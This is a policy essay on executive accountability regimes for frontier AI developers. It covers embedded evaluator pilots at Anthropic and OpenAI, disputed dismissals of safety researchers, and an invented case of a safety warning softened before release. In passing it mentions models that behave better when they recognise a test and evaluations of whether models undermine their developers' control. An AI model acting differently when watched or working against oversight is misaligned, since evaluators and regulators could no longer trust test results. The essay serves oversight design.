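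Standards for procedure could come sooner. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests turning vague commitments into specific controls, a method familiar from Sarbanes-Oxley. For example, "we will test our models rigorously" could become "the evaluation team will finish the listed tests and send its report to the chief executive five days before release". Anyone can check whether the report arrived, even though experts may disagree about which tests are best. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, note that the UK regime has never required managers to do every task themselves, so a chief executive would not have to run the tests or understand every result.

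#### Inspectors who can find a breach

Bank supervisors can demand documents and question staff. Public companies have outside auditors, and aviation inspectors can check an airline's records against its aircraft. Without such people, a regulator learns of a breach only from an accident or an insider.

Outsiders used to test AI models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Pre-release tests also don't check the procedures around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

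Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its findings. The first results came in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted.

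Redaction would be less of a problem if METR also reported to a regulator. Banks' supervisory reports are normally confidential too, but the regulator that receives them can act on everything in them. METR doesn't report to a regulator, so its main audience is the public, which sees only what Anthropic allows.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, objecting that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies' employees, and no power that Anthropic cannot take away. The last objection is the strongest, and more staff would not fix it. The first two are reasons for caution, though METR disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which suggests that it is not simply deferring to the company.

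OpenAI announced a more limited scheme on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Their access is limited to an agreed scope, but they may explain the limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

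Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September, but no regulator can hold him to that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise.

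##### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Inspectors also need employees who will talk to them. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. The two sides disagree about why they lost their jobs, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports:

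- OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information. It denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and has not published specific reasons.
- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's e-mail. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked it to remove that access.
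- Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Their joint letter adds that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A developer has to be able to dismiss anyone who mishandles secrets, including a safety researcher. But the three feared that their dismissals would make other employees afraid to speak, and that could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Staff who deal with outside assessors cannot tell what they are allowed to do if the company will not explain what their colleagues did wrong.

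A regime for AI could require a developer to tell a regulator, in confidence, why it dismissed anyone who works with assessors. It could also make one executive responsible for protecting contact between staff and assessors. UK regulators used such a power when they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower.

Developers' voluntary schemes are a useful trial of inspection, but a law would have to make them permanent. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, asked Congress in September to consider requiring embedded evaluation. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills, argues more broadly for government supervisors. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that giving officials so much discretion is risky and should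 be a last resort, but concludes that no other approach could manage the dangers while preserving innovation.

#### A named person with real power

The executive named at a frontier developer should be someone who can stop a release and move computing power from training models to testing them, because computing power and release decisions matter most there. This will usually be the chief executive.

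A founder's power can limit the authority of other executives and the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so no other executive there can be sure of making the final decision. Sam Altman did not have a majority of the votes at OpenAI, but when the board dismissed him in November 2023, he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Aviation and banking rules are both meant to cover whoever really holds the power, even if that is someone at a parent company or a controlling shareholder. An AI law could likewise require a developer to name whoever can overrule its release decisions, whatever that person's title. Disciplining a founder who breaks the rules would be harder. A board that the founder controls is unlikely to act, and banning the founder from management would change little if the founder could still appoint and instruct a successor. The regulator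 would therefore also need the power to restrict the founder's votes.

#### A failure that leads to one area

It can be hard to trace a harm to one part of a developer. A model's dangerous behaviour might come from its training data, the way researchers rewarded it, a gap in the tests, or a customer who removed a safeguard. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that thousands of people may contribute to the processes behind a decision.

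Under the UK regime, a regulator has to trace only the breach of a rule, not the harm. If the rule is that nobody may release a model before the evaluation team finishes its tests, the regulator can identify when the breach happened and who made the decision, even if nobody learns why the model behaved as it did. Aviation rules make this simpler still by requiring a single accountable manager.

Automation could undermine this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told senators in September that AI was writing almost all of the leading companies' code. If a thousand agents change a training system overnight, a record of which employee approved each change may be false. ARI would have developers report what share of such work people actually examine, and whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge it. Those reports would give an executive responsible for automated research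 specific measures to answer for.

#### Punishment that still matters after a catastrophe

An aviation regulator can act against an airline long before a crash. This is the right approach for AI, because punishing an executive after an irreversible catastrophe would come too late for the victims, and the threat of punishment would not have deterred an executive who sincerely thought the model was safe. The offence should therefore be skipping a required test or signing a false statement, even if the release turns out to be harmless.

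Some FCA investigations last so long that a frontier developer might release many generations of models before one ended. A regulator would therefore need the power to pause a model, or suspend a person's authority over releases, while it investigates.

Fines are a poor deterrent for founders. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a developer worth $500 billion, and an early release would raise the company's value by 0.2%. The founder would gain $100 million. If one such release in 15 led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion to outweigh the gain. No regulator has fined a senior manager close to that much. Losing control of the company might deter a founder, and so might a rule that makes executives hold their shares for several years after a major release.

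### An invented case: a warning that became milder

Suppose a fictional developer, Calder AI, plans to release a model on June 10. Its safety framework forbids release if the model, with its safeguards on, breaks into a simulated company network in more than 10% of attempts. The evaluation team plans 100 attempts. In May it asks for 1,000 chips for ten days to finish them, which would cost $720,000 at $3 per chip per hour. The head of research refuses because the chips are training the next model, so the team makes only 40 attempts.

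The model succeeds in nine of the 40, or 22.5%. If its true success rate were 10%, a result that high would occur less than 2% of the time. The warning then travels upward:

1. The evaluation team writes that the model is over the limit, and that Calder should not release it until engineers have strengthened the safeguards and the team has tested them fully. This would take three weeks.
2. The head of evaluations, who reports to the head of research, changes this to "may be over the limit" and calls further testing "desirable".
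3. The chief safety officer tells the release committee that the results are "close to the limit" and that testing continues.
4. The chief executive, who chairs the committee, approves the release. A rival released a similar model the week before.

In July, criminals use the model to break into the network of a hospital group, which cancels operations for four days. A California law would let the state fine Calder for breaking Calder's own published framework, but the three people who passed on or acted on the warning would face no penalty under that law.

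#### Under a responsibilities map

Calder's map makes the head of research responsible for allocating computing, the chief safety officer for testing and for reporting the results, and the chief executive for release decisions. The breach is the release of a model over the limit, and a regulator would have to show that each of them failed to take reasonable steps.

The chief safety officer is the most exposed. An officer who had read the original memo could hardly defend describing 22.5% as "close to" 10%. One who had read only the edited version relied on someone else's assurance, much as Carlos Abarca did at TSB. The chief executive could say that the summary was misleading, but "close to the limit" could mean above or below it, and nobody asked which. The head of research would have to justify refusing $720,000 of computing for tests that the framework depended on. The head of evaluations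 is too junior to be a senior manager, but would still have to follow the conduct rules.

Before the failure, a regulator might have seen from the map that the evaluators reported to an executive who wanted their chips. A chief safety officer personally responsible for reporting the results would have had a good reason to read the original memo. The design's weakness is that three executives share responsibility for the failure, and each can blame the other two.

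#### Under a signed safety certification

Here the chief executive and the chief safety officer sign a certificate that accompanies the safety report Calder publishes at release. In it, they state that they have reviewed the report, that it is accurate as far as they know, and that they have procedures to bring important test results to them.

If the report describes the model as within its limit, the chief executive's statement about accuracy may still be true, because the chief executive never saw the figure of 22.5%. The statement about procedures is harder to defend, because Calder let a manager who answered to the head of research rewrite the evaluators' conclusion, and the two officers had no way of seeing the original. An officer who knew the figure and signed anyway could face prosecution.

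This design would probably have made Calder collect a signed form from the evaluation team before release. The form would have helped if it required the team to state whether the model was over the limit and if it went directly to both officers. A general question about whether testing had followed company policy might have produced another signature without revealing the problem. A quarterly certificate like those in Sarbanes-Oxley could have arrived weeks after the release.

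A certificate has one large gap. If Calder had published the 22.5% result and released the model anyway, the officers could have signed honestly.

#### Under an accountable manager

The chief executive controls computing and release, and is therefore the accountable manager. The head of evaluations can take a warning directly to the chief executive, who must make sure that testing has enough resources.

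The request for chips would have mattered most. In May the chief executive could have paid $720,000 for the full tests, delayed the release, or cancelled it, but could not lawfully have released the model on time with the tests unfinished. If the head of research refused the chips without telling anyone, the chief executive would have to explain why the company had no system for detecting the refusal.

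After the attack, the regulator could suspend Calder's permission to offer the model without first proving that anyone was at fault. But everything would depend on one person. Direct access also helps only if someone uses it, and the head of evaluations chose to soften the warning instead.

| Design | Who answers first | What it would probably have changed | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
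| Responsibilities map | Chief safety officer, then the chief executive and head of research | The safety officer reads the original memo | Each executive relies on the others |
| Safety certification | Chief executive and chief safety officer | Test results reach both signers | An honest report of a dangerous release |
| Accountable manager | Chief executive | The team gets its chips, or the release waits | A warning that nobody takes to the top |

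### A combined design

The accountable manager is the best starting point, because Calder's trouble began with a decision about resources that only the chief executive could settle. Adding one element from each of the other designs would cover most of what that role leaves out.

The law could borrow the certificate from Sarbanes-Oxley and require one for each major model, before the developer first uses the model widely inside the company and again before release. The accountable executive and the head of evaluations would both sign it, with the evaluation team's original conclusions attached. As in New York's cybersecurity rules, they could instead acknowledge that the model fails the company's standard and explain what they intend to do about it.

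Calder could take from the SMCR a short responsibilities map covering perhaps five jobs: training, evaluation, security, release and contact with outside assessors. The head of evaluations should not report to the head of research. Calder does not need thirty prescribed responsibilities, and a longer map would give its executives more boundaries to argue about.

At Calder, the chief executive would then have seen the words "over the limit" above the signature line. A determined chief executive could still have filed an acknowledgment and released the model. Preventing that requires an examiner who sees the filing immediately and a regulator that can order a pause. The examiners could come from METR or a similar group at first, as long as they reported to the regulator and the developer could not redact what the regulator saw.

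The combination has drawbacks. A developer that updates its models every few weeks might produce certificates as routinely as banks once certified junior traders, so the law should reserve them for models with significantly greater abilities or new uses. The head of evaluations might also write blander conclusions because a regulator will read them. Examiners could check for this by comparing the conclusions with the raw test results and talking to the people who ran the tests.

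Lawmakers could introduce these measures in stages. A state that already requires developers to publish a safety framework could add the certificate and its attachment without creating a licence or deciding which tests are best. The evaluators who write the attachment would still need protection from retaliation. Resident examiners, approval of executives and the power to pause a model would need a larger regulator, and probably a federal law.
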